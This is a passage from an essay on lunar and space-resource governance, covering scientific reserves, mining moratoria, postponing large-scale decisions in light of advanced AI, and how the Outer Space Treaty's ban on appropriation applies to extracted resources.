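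In July 2026 astronomers debated a much larger reserve, as the Royal Astronomical Society's *NAM 2026 Debate* (2026) reports. The motion was that the far side of the Moon "shall be preserved solely for scientific endeavours". Joe Silk and Jonathan McDowell, who also wrote the paper on lunar water, spoke for it. Silk argued that the most important observations are decades away, so governments must protect the conditions for them now. McDowell said the next few years would set a precedent for the whole Solar System. Nikita Chiu, who studies technology governance, replied that exploration needs commercial money so that it depends less on government budgets, and that industry and science can coexist under suitable rules.

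Support for the motion rose from 68 to 76 per cent during the debate. The vote took place at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting, so it is poor evidence of wider opinion. The more informative result is that, even there, about a quarter of the audience did not support the motion.

The main weakness of the scientific case is that it rests on the value of knowledge to people, who can weigh it against other things they want. A telescope may be worth more than a fuel depot, but a future assembly of all states could reasonably decide otherwise. Much of the science also calls for giving researchers priority rather than closing sites. Once researchers have sampled a crater's ice, they have less reason to keep miners out. Open Lunar's *Science Does not Exist in a (Lunar) Vacuum* quotes a guide whose writers doubt that preservation requires exclusion. They suggest shared-use rules, zones that can change,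 and taking turns, and they worry that protection could entrench inequality. Few countries can put a telescope on the Moon, so a reserve for science would at first mostly serve those few.

Astronomers can argue that nobody knows what questions later scientists will have. NASA kept some Apollo samples sealed for about fifty years so that researchers could study them with instruments that did not exist in 1972. The same reasoning supports leaving several craters untouched, but not all of them. It applies less well to radio silence on the Moon's far side, because switching off a transmitter there would restore the silence.

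### Calls for a moratorium

Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reported on 20 November that researchers were calling for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the whole Moon, including the ice mine. They fear that moving too fast could irreversibly damage the lunar environment and that a rush for resources could obscure material of scientific value.

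Florian Rabitz, Inga Popovaitė and Vidas Vilčinskas proposed a temporary freeze in March, in an article published by Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania (KTU, 2026). The freeze would stop everything on the Moon that lacks a clear scientific rationale, so it would presumably cover hotels and the burial of human ashes as well as mining. They want to give governments time to write rules on safety, sustainability, environmental assessment and the sharing of benefits, but they set no end date. If governments never agreed on the rules, the freeze could become permanent, and any state that preferred a closed Moon would have a reason to prolong the talks.

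The Lithuanian proposal does not imply that mining is beyond anyone's power to permit, only that governments lack adequate rules for now.

### Whether lifeless rock has value of its own

A closure that no agreement could lift needs a stronger basis than human benefit, because people can give up their own benefits. Some philosophers base it on the idea that celestial bodies have intrinsic value, meaning value that does not depend on their use to anyone. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site? (2025)* describes a "conservationist" school of thought that treats planets and moons as objects of care, to which people have moral obligations. Writers in this school often take the Wilderness Act or the Antarctic Treaty as a model. One of them, Sullivan, admits that an ethics centred on planets would be hard to put into force.

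The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III gave an early version of the argument in 1986. He argued that natural processes produce places with a character and history of their own, and that people should respect any place distinctive enough to deserve a proper name. This standard is more workable than protecting every rock. It would allow mining on an ordinary plain of regolith but might protect a crater that has kept its ice for billions of years.

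The usual objection is that rock has no interests. Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a stone cannot suffer, so nothing we do to it could affect its welfare. Joel Feinberg had argued a year earlier that mere things cannot have rights because they have no wishes, aims or good of their own. If so, nobody can wrong a crater, and a duty to preserve it must be owed to the people who care about it, who could release others from that duty.

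Defenders reply that something can be valuable without having interests. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every living thing within reach. Many people feel that this would be wrong even though no human would be left to suffer from it. But the example involves living things, and the feeling weakens if the last person only smashes boulders. People may also find it hard to picture the empty landscape without imagining themselves there to miss it.

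Writing in 1999 about plans to make other planets habitable, Robert Sparrow argued that someone who remakes a whole world for convenience shows arrogance and blindness to beauty. His argument doesn't depend on whether a rock can have interests, but he was criticizing an attitude that a company carefully taking ice from one crater might not have.

Intrinsic value would support closing places to everyone, because nobody is entitled to waive the claim it creates, but it is the hardest of the three grounds to establish. Keeping places for science or for later users is easier to justify, but those grounds support closures that people could lift when circumstances change. They do give a strong reason to act early, because a government can reopen a crater it closed by mistake but cannot restore one that miners have emptied. During a closure, though, people who could have used the ice go without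 it.

### What could make a closure binding

Existing planetary protection policy deals with contamination, not with whether a place should be closed. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes standards that space agencies use to meet their duty under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty to avoid harmful contamination. For missions to the Moon's poles and shadowed craters, COSPAR asks operators to list the organic materials they carry. It does not forbid them to land or remove ice, and it cannot punish anyone who ignores its standards. Its rules for the parts of Mars where microbes from Earth might grow are much stricter, but they require very clean spacecraft rather than closing the area.

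The International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations, which bind its member states, already give the far side some protection. They define a "shielded zone" there and prohibit transmissions that would disturb radio astronomy, with exceptions that include communications for space research. A mining company could still dig in the zone as long as its radios complied.

Article 7 of the Moon Agreement requires parties to report areas of special scientific interest so that states can consider making them international scientific preserves. The parties have never designated one, and a preserve would not bind the United States, Russia or China.

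Signatories of the Artemis Accords could create voluntary reserves, but the Accords protect historic sites and not research sites. Safety zones surround an operation, so an observatory could have one, but a crater left empty for future scientists could not.

A government could enforce closures by refusing to license mining at listed sites, and NASA could write the same list into its contracts, as Congress told it to do for the Apollo landing sites. But a national ban would bind only companies under that government's control. If the United States closed a crater on its own, a Chinese company could still mine it, so every government has a reason to wait for the others. Several governments could remove much of that reason by adopting the same list at the same time, much as the Antarctic Treaty countries jointly agreed to ban mining in Antarctica.

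### Whether a reserve would be appropriation

Closing a place to everyone means controlling it, which may conflict with the ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. A government can close a crater to its own companies without appropriating it, because other countries remain free to go there. If it tried to keep other countries out, even for conservation, it would be exercising authority that Article II denies it and breaching the right of free access in Article I.

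Scientific equipment can have the same effect without any declaration. In 2016 Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski described a simple radio telescope, a long wire laid along one of the polar ridges that are in sunlight most of the time. Anyone who came close would spoil its observations, so its owner could effectively hold the whole ridge by invoking other states' duty of due regard. SpaceWatch.Global's *One Moon, Many Interests* (2025) reports that some people want protective zones of up to 50 kilometres around scientific sites. If that is the radius, one zone would cover about 7,900 square kilometres, and the country with instruments at its centre would get most of the benefit.

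A reserve that many states agree on is easier to defend, because none of them acquires the place and each accepts the same limits. States outside the agreement would still have their right of access. Article I protects access but does not expressly mention mining, so a reserve that lets any country's scientists visit but bars extraction fits the treaty better than one that nobody may enter. Cockell and Horneck's parks, which visitors could enter on foot along set routes, come close to the first kind.

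## The view that large-scale decisions should be postponed

Closing a crater to mining is a decision about its use. Other writers think that nobody should yet make the largest decisions, such as who may own the asteroids or collect most of the Sun's energy. On their view, the ice company might keep its licence for a small mine, but neither its government nor COPUOS could validly permit mining on a scale that decided who controls the Solar System's resources. The scientists' moratorium, by contrast, would stop small mines too.

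Proponents of postponement argue that any consent given today is incomplete because a minister who signs a mining law cannot know what it will allow once advanced AI has changed the economy. They add that most of the people who will live with the result have not been born.

### A race for resources beyond Earth

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe the danger in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. They argue that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. They call this an intelligence explosion. Robots could then build factories that make more robots, and production would no longer depend on the number of human workers. Earth catches only a tiny share of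 the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually become far larger than industry on Earth.

A country or company that reached those resources first could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used better military technology to grow from a modest state in the mid-1500s into an empire about 50 times larger by 1900, and still benefits from the territory. The comparison supports the claim that early gains last, but it doesn't show that a country could make them peacefully, because Russia fought for much of its land.

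In space, the leader would not need to attack anyone or make anyone poorer. Nozick allows people to take unowned things if others end up no worse off, so his condition would not rule this out. The objection is about power, because a country that is no poorer than before can still lose any influence over a neighbour with thousands of times its resources.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill explains how a short head start could become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then for forty more. He also thinks distant star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first owners could keep them indefinitely. An auction would not solve this problem, because it would favour whoever was richest at the time.

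Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. First, one power might win control of the Earth, probably through AI. If nobody did, powers would compete for the Sun's energy, which one of them could capture with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If that left no winner either, rivals would compete to settle the galaxy. Stone regards that outcome as a failure because it would bring conflict and waste.

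The contest for the Sun's energy matters most for mining law. Machines would mine asteroids to make solar collectors, which would power more mining. Most of the growth would come near the end, so a small head start could become a huge lead. A company that already had mines in space would start ahead, and might at first look like any other mining company. Stone thought there was only about a 20 per cent chance that someone could hide such a project this way, and even then not for long.

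Tom Davidson, another Forethought researcher, replied that the economy on Earth has so much room to grow that one country might gain a decisive advantage without going into space. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argues that space resources would make a country dominant only if the race for them were winner-takes-all, for example if a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of the Solar System's resources. Otherwise they would only entrench a country that was already dominant. Stone accepted that the contest in space might not matter much, but thought growth on Earth could reach a limit first.

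If Davidson is right, AI rules matter more than mining rules for preventing one power from dominating, though mining rules could still affect whether that dominance ever ended. Both sides' estimates are little more than informed guesses, because they concern machines that nobody has built.

### Approval, triggers and expiry dates

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes several ways to delay large-scale decisions. States could ban the use of certain types or quantities of space resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claimed or used them. Either measure would go well beyond the draft UN principles, which would let a licensing state proceed over another state's objection.

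The restrictions could also take effect only after a trigger. MacAskill's examples are the start of an intelligence explosion and the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A government that signed such an agreement would give up nothing immediately. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on questions far in the future, because they care less about gains they may not be around to collect, but it concedes that this is not obviously true in practice.

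The Moon Agreement's own trigger, feasibility, remains undefined. A numerical threshold is clearer but can measure the wrong thing. One per cent of world output is a little over a trillion dollars. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over 300 billion dollars and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that it could pass a trillion by 2040. Satellite services make up much of that industry, so they could push it past the threshold before anyone had mined anything. A country that mined asteroids for its own use and sold nothing might barely appear in the figures. The start of an intelligence explosion would be even harder to date, and the companies that knew first would have reasons to keep quiet.

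MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless lawmakers renew them. If AI made events move much faster, they could instead expire after a set amount of computation. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that about half of all living adults would be dead within that time.

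Madison replied that if laws kept expiring, most property rights would expire with them. People would fight over whether to revive the old rights, and the uncertainty would discourage work and investment. An investor in a lunar mine might well raise the same objection, especially if the mine needed 25 years to pay for itself.

The effect of an expiry date also depends on whether it applies to a ban or a permission. A government that wanted to postpone large-scale mining would put expiry dates on its permissions and not on its restrictions, because companies may start digging when a ban on large mines lapses but must stop when a permission lapses.

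### The Intelsat precedent

MacAskill's main example of a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States had to win some European support.

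In return for these temporary terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. The United States gave up much of its control under these agreements, which capped its vote at 40 per cent and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself.

Everyone involved had expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could wait for a stronger bargaining position, and the Americans wanted to start quickly while they were ahead. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a country whose lead was growing might be less willing to make this trade. It could also reopen the talks and demand better terms.

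The interim agreements did not postpone the project either. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, four years before the talks on permanent terms began. Starting early did little harm because operators replace satellites when they wear out, but nobody can replace the ice that a mine uses under interim rules. The United States also kept the UN and developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for a few leading states starting work under provisional rules than for everyone waiting until all can decide.

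### People who cannot be asked

*Influencing United Nations Space Governance* quotes a UN report, *Our Common Agenda*, which warns that growing congestion and competition in space "could imperil access and use by succeeding generations." These generations cannot consent now, and the philosopher Derek Parfit raised a further difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A decision to mine the Solar System quickly would change where people work, whom they marry and when they have children, and therefore who is born. After a century or two, almost nobody alive would have existed if governments had chosen to wait. Someone born into a depleted Solar System could not say that the choice had made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. If their life was worth living, it is hard to say whom the miners wronged, and if the miners wronged nobody, they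 did not need consent.

Parfit did not conclude that depletion was acceptable, because he thought an outcome could be worse without being worse for any particular person. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, who developed the idea of a planetary trust in the 1980s, responded to the puzzle by treating the rights of future generations as rights of the group, whoever its members turn out to be. On this view, a company that emptied every accessible crater would violate a claim of the next generation as a whole. The puzzle also doesn't arise for children who are already alive and will be adults when large-scale mining begins.

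Under these answers, later people have a claim but cannot speak for themselves, so someone has to act for them. Under trusteeship, the present generation manages space resources for its successors. A trustee may use up an asset if it leaves something of equal value, as Norway does by putting its oil revenue into a fund and spending only a small part each year. By this standard, a state could let the ice company empty a crater if it invested enough of the proceeds. But the trustees also benefit from spending, and the beneficiaries cannot sue them. Courts can partly make up for this. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of their own generation and those not yet born.

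Another approach, hypothetical consent, asks what later people would accept if they could take part. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles without knowing which generation they belonged to. People in that position would probably let early generations mine some of the ice but not all of it. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. It can help show that a rule is fair, but not that anyone agreed to it. Guesses about what people would accept also become less reliable the further ahead they look. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, and nobody knows what digital beings would want from an asteroid.

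Keeping options open requires no such guess, because the present generation avoids steps that would prevent later people from choosing for themselves. This approach suits the largest questions, such as who owns the asteroid belt, because a wrong answer could last indefinitely and there is little need to answer now. It is less useful for the ice mine. Mining the ice removes an option, but leaving it alone could deny the next generation fuel and experience that would have given it other options. Trusteeship is the better guide there, because it allows the present generation to use the ice and specifies what to leave in return.

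### What delay costs

If cautious states delayed mining and reckless ones did not, the reckless ones would end up with the resources and with more power over later rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that a race for newly valuable resources favours the least scrupulous. 80,000 Hours notes that serious delays sometimes need more international agreement than is realistic, and prefers to work out in advance how to allocate property. MacAskill concedes that the world will probably not choose to delay.

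In the same essay, he compares the problem of slowing AI to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if the other then cheats too. Rivals can take small steps, watch each other and retaliate against cheating. This approach should work fairly well for lunar mining, because satellites can photograph a mine at the Moon's south pole. It should work less well for asteroids, which are far away and numerous. The approach also works only if no single act of cheating is decisive.

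MacAskill suggests a less demanding step in a shorter essay, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* States would agree on a reading of the Outer Space Treaty that makes seizing resources on a large scale clearly illegal. Companies could still mine, but a state that took most of a resource could not claim lawful title to it, and other states would have grounds to object before it became too strong to stop.

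If everyone waits, people also go without cheaper fuel in space and any new industries that would have followed. They may learn less about how mining affects the Moon, since some of that knowledge comes from mining itself. Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2003 paper that each second of delay in settling space on the largest scale wastes an immense number of potential lives. Yet he concluded that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His argument supports waiting only if waiting reduces that risk, and it relies on treating possible people who are never born as a loss, which many philosophers reject.

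Finally, someone has to decide when the waiting ends. There is no agreed test of whether humanity has become wise enough, and if all states vote on it, each government regains its veto. In a 1991 protocol, the Antarctic Treaty countries decided in advance who could end their ban on mining and what had to exist first. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can call a conference to review it. Even then, the ban stays until a binding system for judging mining proposals is in force. The countries could agree to this partly because nobody was then making money from Antarctic minerals.

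### Bargains before anyone knows who will win

Moorhouse has since argued that waiting can destroy the chance of a fair agreement. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), he compares early bargains with insurance, which a homeowner must buy before lightning strikes. His main example is a deal to share future resources that the United States and China make while neither knows which will come out ahead.

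Suppose two parties each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise fall back to 1 unit. Suppose also that both value every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 1 to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because ½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100. An equal split would give each 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

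The terms of a deal worsen as each side's odds of winning become clearer. An equal split appeals to both sides only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. A country with a 95 per cent chance would hold out for at least 6,300 units, so a later bargain would mostly reflect power. MacAskill's expiring agreements have a similar problem. Moorhouse points out that two rivals who know a deal will end soon may race to be stronger when they renegotiate.

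The calculation assumes that the two governments agree about the odds. If each were 95 per cent sure of winning, each would demand at least 6,300 of the 10,000 units, so there would be no deal. It is also unclear how they would enforce a deal. Moorhouse considers letting both sides grow in step, building AI systems that punish cheating, and setting up a joint enforcement body. He is unsure whether any of these would work, but is more hopeful than not.

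He also says that such deals leave nobody else worse off, which is harder to accept. Under the Outer Space Treaty, neither country can own what they would be dividing. Not knowing who will win makes the bargain fairer between the two of them, but no fairer to Brazil, the Navajo Nation or people not yet born. As at the Berlin Conference, others could divide everything without including those who have claims to it.

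Moorhouse accepts that people might make deals before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most sold them almost at once for very little. He suggests safeguards, such as limiting how much of their future resources people can trade away and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when made.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Moorhouse's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people to interpret them fairly later. One such principle could be a cap on the share of space resources that any country or company may own, a safeguard Moorhouse also considers. States could set the cap before anyone knew whom it would restrain, and without dividing the resources among themselves. It would have to apply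 to the combined share of companies under common control, or an owner near the limit could register another company.

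## Does taking resources count as appropriating a celestial body?

Limiting how much of space anyone may own makes sense only if owning some of it is allowed. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". If mining ice counts as appropriating part of the Moon, a government has no power to license a company to do it, even if a group of friendly states agrees.

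The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to interpret a treaty. Lawyers start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read them in the context of the whole treaty and in light of its purpose, and take account of what the parties have since agreed or done. They then turn to the drafting records to confirm the result, or if the meaning is still unclear. The convention is newer than the Outer Space Treaty, but its rules of interpretation still apply to that treaty because the International Court of Justice treats them as customary international law.

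### The wording

On the permissive reading, Article II protects the celestial body as territory. States used to gain territory by occupying and governing it. In the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, an arbitrator awarded a small island near the Philippines to the Netherlands because the Dutch had exercised authority there for a long time, while the United States based its claim on Spain's discovery of the island. Article II prevents states from gaining territory this way on the Moon, so a state could run a base there for a century without gaining the ground underneath. The phrase "by means of use" would then prevent anyone from gaining territory on the Moon by using it, but would not prohibit them from using up a piece of it.

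Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban on appropriation exists to prevent conflicts over rival territorial claims and does not extend to mining water and minerals. Su would still prohibit property claims over resources in the ground. Su is a Chinese law professor in Wuhan and does not speak for the Chinese government, but the argument is clearly not only an American one.

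Those who think the ban covers resources argue that Article II prohibits appropriation by "use" and by "any other means". The Moon consists of its materials, and the drafters did not separate the surface from its contents. If a state may not own a crater floor, it seems odd that its companies could acquire the floor by digging it up. Radi's 2024 paper *Space Mining in Practice* traces the dispute to the article's wording, which leaves open whether the ban covers only the surface or also the subsurface and its materials.

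The word "use" does not settle the question, because it covers both using something that can be returned, like a library book, and using something up, like petrol. The International Institute of Space Law's *Does International Space Law Either Permit or Prohibit the Taking of Resources* (2016), a study by members of the field's main academic body, found no agreed ordinary meaning that would decide between the two.

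In 1969 the legal scholar Stephen Gorove raised the argument that a ban on "national" appropriation does not cover private owners. Under that reading, a company could claim a crater itself, not just the material it mines there. The argument is weak because Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, and a company that relies on its government's law for title is hardly acting apart from its nation. The states with mining laws instead rely on the difference between land and extracted material.

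If the treaty doesn't clearly forbid mining, perhaps mining is allowed by default. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision at sea, that nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. The board of the International Institute of Space Law reasoned similarly soon after Congress passed its mining law. Smith (2015), in *New US Asteroid Mining Law May Comply*, reported that the board had concluded the law did not violate the treaty. The board itself was more cautious, calling the law a possible interpretation of the treaty and leaving open whether other states shared it.

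According to Badreddine (2025), in *Space Resource Exploitation*, Luxembourg's Council of State advised in April 2017 that the Outer Space Treaty takes no position on who owns space resources. This gap leaves each state free to write its own law, but other states have no duty to respect the titles granted under it.

### Fish and ice

Defenders compare space mining to fishing on the high seas to explain how a state can license the taking of what it does not own. The comparison also shows that free use of a shared area can include commerce.

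The comparison with the sea is imperfect, though. Unlike the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Outer Space Treaty does not list permitted uses. The Institute's study suggests this was sensible, because a list drawn up in the 1960s might have excluded uses nobody had yet imagined. A deeper difference is that the ice is part of the crater floor, while fish are not part of the sea.

Minerals on the deep seabed are a closer match to those in space, but states chose a different rule for them, so the law of the sea offers a precedent for each side. Under the same convention, nobody gains title to seabed minerals except through the international regime. In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, sent the State Department a claim to exclusive mining rights over 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, and the department declined to recognise it. But in 1980 Congress passed a law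 that treated seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas and disclaimed sovereignty, much as it would for space in 2015. The United States has never joined the convention.

Fishing also differs from mining lunar ice because fish breed. A stock of 1,000 tonnes that grows by a tenth each year can yield 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. If a lunar crater had gathered a million tonnes of ice over two billion years, to use invented figures, it would have gained an average of half a kilogram a year, so in practice any mine would deplete the deposit.

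Because these resources do not renew, the fishing analogy fails to show that taking some today leaves tomorrow's supply intact. This does not affect the argument about title, because a crew that caught the last fish of its kind would still own it. It matters more to the treaty's other duties. The Institute's study concluded that assessing "the interests of all countries" under Article I must take into account how far the resources can run out. On that view, a company might own the ice it mined, and its government might still have breached the treaty by letting it take too much.

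### The rest of the treaty and its purpose

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty protects the freedom to use celestial bodies, Article II bans their national appropriation, and neither article overrides the other. The permissive side argues that a ban on taking anything would leave little freedom to use them, because even a research station that melted ice for its crew would break the law. Restrictive readers can reply that states use space in many ways without consuming it, as when a satellite occupies an orbit for some years and then leaves it for another satellite. They can also justify scientific samples under the separate freedom of scientific investigation, without accepting that resources may be sold.

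Article VIII provides a smaller clue by preserving the ownership of objects launched into space, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". If a crew built a shelter from regolith, somebody would presumably own the shelter and hence the regolith in it. But the drafters may have meant only hardware brought from Earth and assembled there.

Hobe and de Man (2017) describe two ways of reconciling the articles. One reads the treaty as banning all exclusive rights in outer space. The other, which they think most scholars prefer, limits the ban roughly to taking territory. Hobe also edited the Institute's study, so the two works are not independent.

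The treaty's purpose can support either side. Its drafters wanted to prevent a scramble for territory, and a company that claims no land does not start one. But according to the preamble, exploration and use should also benefit all peoples. If usable ice lies in only a few places, a race to remove it could cause the conflict the drafters feared, even if nobody claimed territory.

### What states have done since 1967

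Subsequent practice is what parties do under a treaty after they make it. Under the Vienna Convention, it counts in interpreting the treaty if it "establishes the agreement of the parties". In 1966 the International Law Commission, whose draft became the convention, explained that this meant the parties as a whole. Not every party needs to have acted, but each must have accepted what the others did.

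The International Court of Justice applied this rule strictly in its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling. Australia had relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission to interpret the whaling convention. The court held that resolutions adopted without the support of every party, and in particular without Japan's, could not establish an agreement among the parties.

The practice in space began with the 842 pounds of lunar material that Apollo astronauts brought back, which NASA treats as government property. After Apollo 11 and Apollo 17, President Nixon gave fragments to more than 130 countries, which accepted them as gifts. The Soviet Union gave a few grains to the widow of its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, and Sotheby's sold them in New York in 1993 for $442,500. Pershing's 2019 article *Interpreting the Outer Space Treaty's Non-Appropriation Principle* argues that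 these events began a shift in customary law. In this view, states first understood the treaty's ban on appropriation to cover nearly everything and later made an exception for extracted material.

The shift is easier to see in legal title than in trade. All the lunar material returned by spacecraft weighs less than 400 kilograms, and states collected it for science. A government that accepted a lunar pebble in a glass ball had no reason to think it was approving the mining of the Moon for fuel.

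The Moon Agreement gives better evidence. Steven Freeland, in the Institute's chapter on later practice, notes that the agreement's negotiators repeated the ban on national appropriation and, in the same article, provided for the exploitation of resources. They could hardly have thought that the ban covered all removal. But they provided for exploitation under a common regime. Pershing cites the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, who found that delegates thought any substantial exploitation, especially for profit, needed the consent of the community of states. The negotiations therefore support the permissive view that a miner can own ice, but also the restrictive view that one government may not authorise the mine alone.

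Freeland also wrote that, for states outside the Moon Agreement, celestial bodies "and their resources" are not subject to national appropriation. This is in tension with the study's overall conclusion that mining is not prohibited in itself.

The four national mining laws and the matching sentence in the Artemis Accords are much clearer about commerce. The Accords have 77 signatories, so at least 41 of the 118 parties to the Outer Space Treaty have not signed them.

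### NASA's purchases of lunar soil

In September 2020 NASA tried to supplement these statements with a transaction. It invited companies to collect 50 to 500 grams of lunar soil, send back pictures and data showing what they collected and where, and transfer ownership of the soil to the agency. The soil would stay on the Moon, and NASA would decide later whether to fetch it.

NASA received 22 proposals and in December chose four, for a total of $25,001. The agency would pay a tenth of each price upfront, or ten cents to Lunar Outpost, the lowest bidder, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Picks U.S., Japanese Companies for Lunar Soil Collection* (2020). Officials saw no reason to exclude foreign companies and presented their inclusion as a sign of American leadership and partnership. Including them also had a legal use, because a sale by a company in Japan or Luxembourg would involve a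 second government's law.

At these prices, NASA was paying to set a precedent rather than to obtain material. Jim Bridenstine, then head of the agency, said it was time to establish regulatory certainty for extracting and trading space resources. Main Engine Cut Off's *NASA Selects Companies for Lunar Regolith Purchases* (2020) likewise described the programme as more about precedent than useful science or technology.

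ExecutiveBiz's *NASA Picks Three Companies for Lunar Sample Collection Effort* (2020) gave the planned landing sites. The results were as follows.

| Company | Price | Plan in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ispace Japan | $5,000 | North-eastern near side, 2022 | Its lander crashed in April 2023 |
| Masten Space Systems | $15,000 | South pole, 2023 | It went bankrupt in 2022 without launching |
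| Lunar Outpost | $1 | South pole | Its rover landed in March 2025 inside another company's lander, which tipped over, and never got out |
| ispace Europe | $5,000 | South pole | Its rover was aboard a second ispace lander, which crashed in June 2025 |

By the middle of 2025, nearly five years after the awards, no company had transferred any soil to NASA under these contracts. The contracts are evidence of what the United States believes the law allows, but they have not yet led anyone to extract and sell a space resource on the Moon.

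A successful transfer would also have been a hard test of the distinction between land and extracted material. A rover would have scooped up some dust, photographed it and perhaps put it down again, and that dust would have changed from ground nobody owned to government property after moving no more than a metre.

Later purchases may matter more. Interlune (2026), a Seattle company that plans to extract helium-3 from lunar soil, reports nearly $500 million in binding orders, some from the US Department of Energy. If it delivers, governments will have to respond to a real trade in lunar resources.

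### Protest and silence

By protesting, a government stops others from treating its conduct as acceptance. If one party to the treaty openly rejects an interpretation, the parties as a whole have not agreed on it.

Russia has protested, though not consistently. When President Trump signed his order on space resources in April 2020, a deputy head of the Russian space agency compared it to colonial powers seizing territory. The Kremlin's spokesman said that any attempt to privatise space would be unacceptable, but declined to say whether the order was such an attempt. Yet a year earlier, a Russian deputy prime minister had announced that Moscow had offered Luxembourg a cooperation agreement that would include space mining. Russia later objected more clearly to private title when it proposed in the UN working group that resources keep their international status after extraction. Other delegations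 have told COPUOS that national mining laws breach Article II.

Because of these objections, the mining laws and the Accords do not establish the agreement of all the parties. The objections do not prove the restrictive reading either, since a protest shows only that whoever made it disagrees.

Most parties have said nothing. The International Court of Justice dealt with silence in the 1962 *Temple of Preah Vihear* case, between Cambodia and Thailand. French surveyors had drawn a border map that placed the temple on the Cambodian side, and Siam (now Thailand) received copies in 1908. Siamese officials did not object for decades, even after a French official received a Siamese prince at the ruins under the French flag in 1930. The court held that Thailand had accepted the map.

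Siam knew about the map, had territory at stake, and had many chances to respond. A government without a space programme may not have heard that a foreign agency signed a one-dollar contract for dust, and it loses nothing if the sale goes ahead, so its silence is weak evidence of acceptance. Silence would be stronger evidence after a large mine had begun selling ice, particularly from a government with the lawyers and interests to object. Pershing gives weight to the fact that nobody challenged the American statement in 1979 that the Moon Agreement's words "in place" let miners own what they remove. This is a stronger case than the dust contract, because the delegates were in the room discussing that text.

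A consensus at the UN could do more to settle the question than scattered acts by states. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that an agreement among the parties about a treaty's meaning need not be binding for interpreters to take it into account. If the states in COPUOS and the General Assembly accepted the disputed sentence that extraction is not inherently appropriation, they would considerably strengthen the reading that permits extraction, even if the sentence appeared in non-binding principles.

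### The drafting records

Because the earlier steps leave the meaning unclear, interpreters may consult the negotiating records, which contain the best evidence for the restrictive reading. On 4 August 1966 the Belgian delegate noted that several delegations took the ban to cover the creation of "titles to property in private law" as well as sovereignty, and apparently no one contradicted him. The French delegate welcomed a ban on claims of "sovereignty or property rights in space". Pershing concludes from such statements that the drafters meant to forbid nearly all appropriation, including of extractable resources.

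The last step goes further than the delegates' statements do. Neither delegate mentioned minerals, and title to property could mean title to land. A letter from Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, had listed among the key points for the treaty that nobody should claim sovereignty over celestial bodies. That fits a ban on claiming territory at least as well as a ban on taking ice. The French delegate had also asked that summer whether "use" included exploitation, which suggests that the negotiators saw the question and left it open.

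Few of the treaty's present parties took part in that conversation. A committee of 28 states drafted the text, and van Eijk (2025), in *The exclusive making of space law*, draws on 18 archives to show how newly independent countries were kept from participating fully. Obstacles ranged from the UN's handling of documents to racial segregation in the United States, where the UN has its headquarters. It is therefore doubtful that the remarks of a few delegates reflect the shared intention of all the parties, whichever side those remarks support.

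### A peak held by a wire

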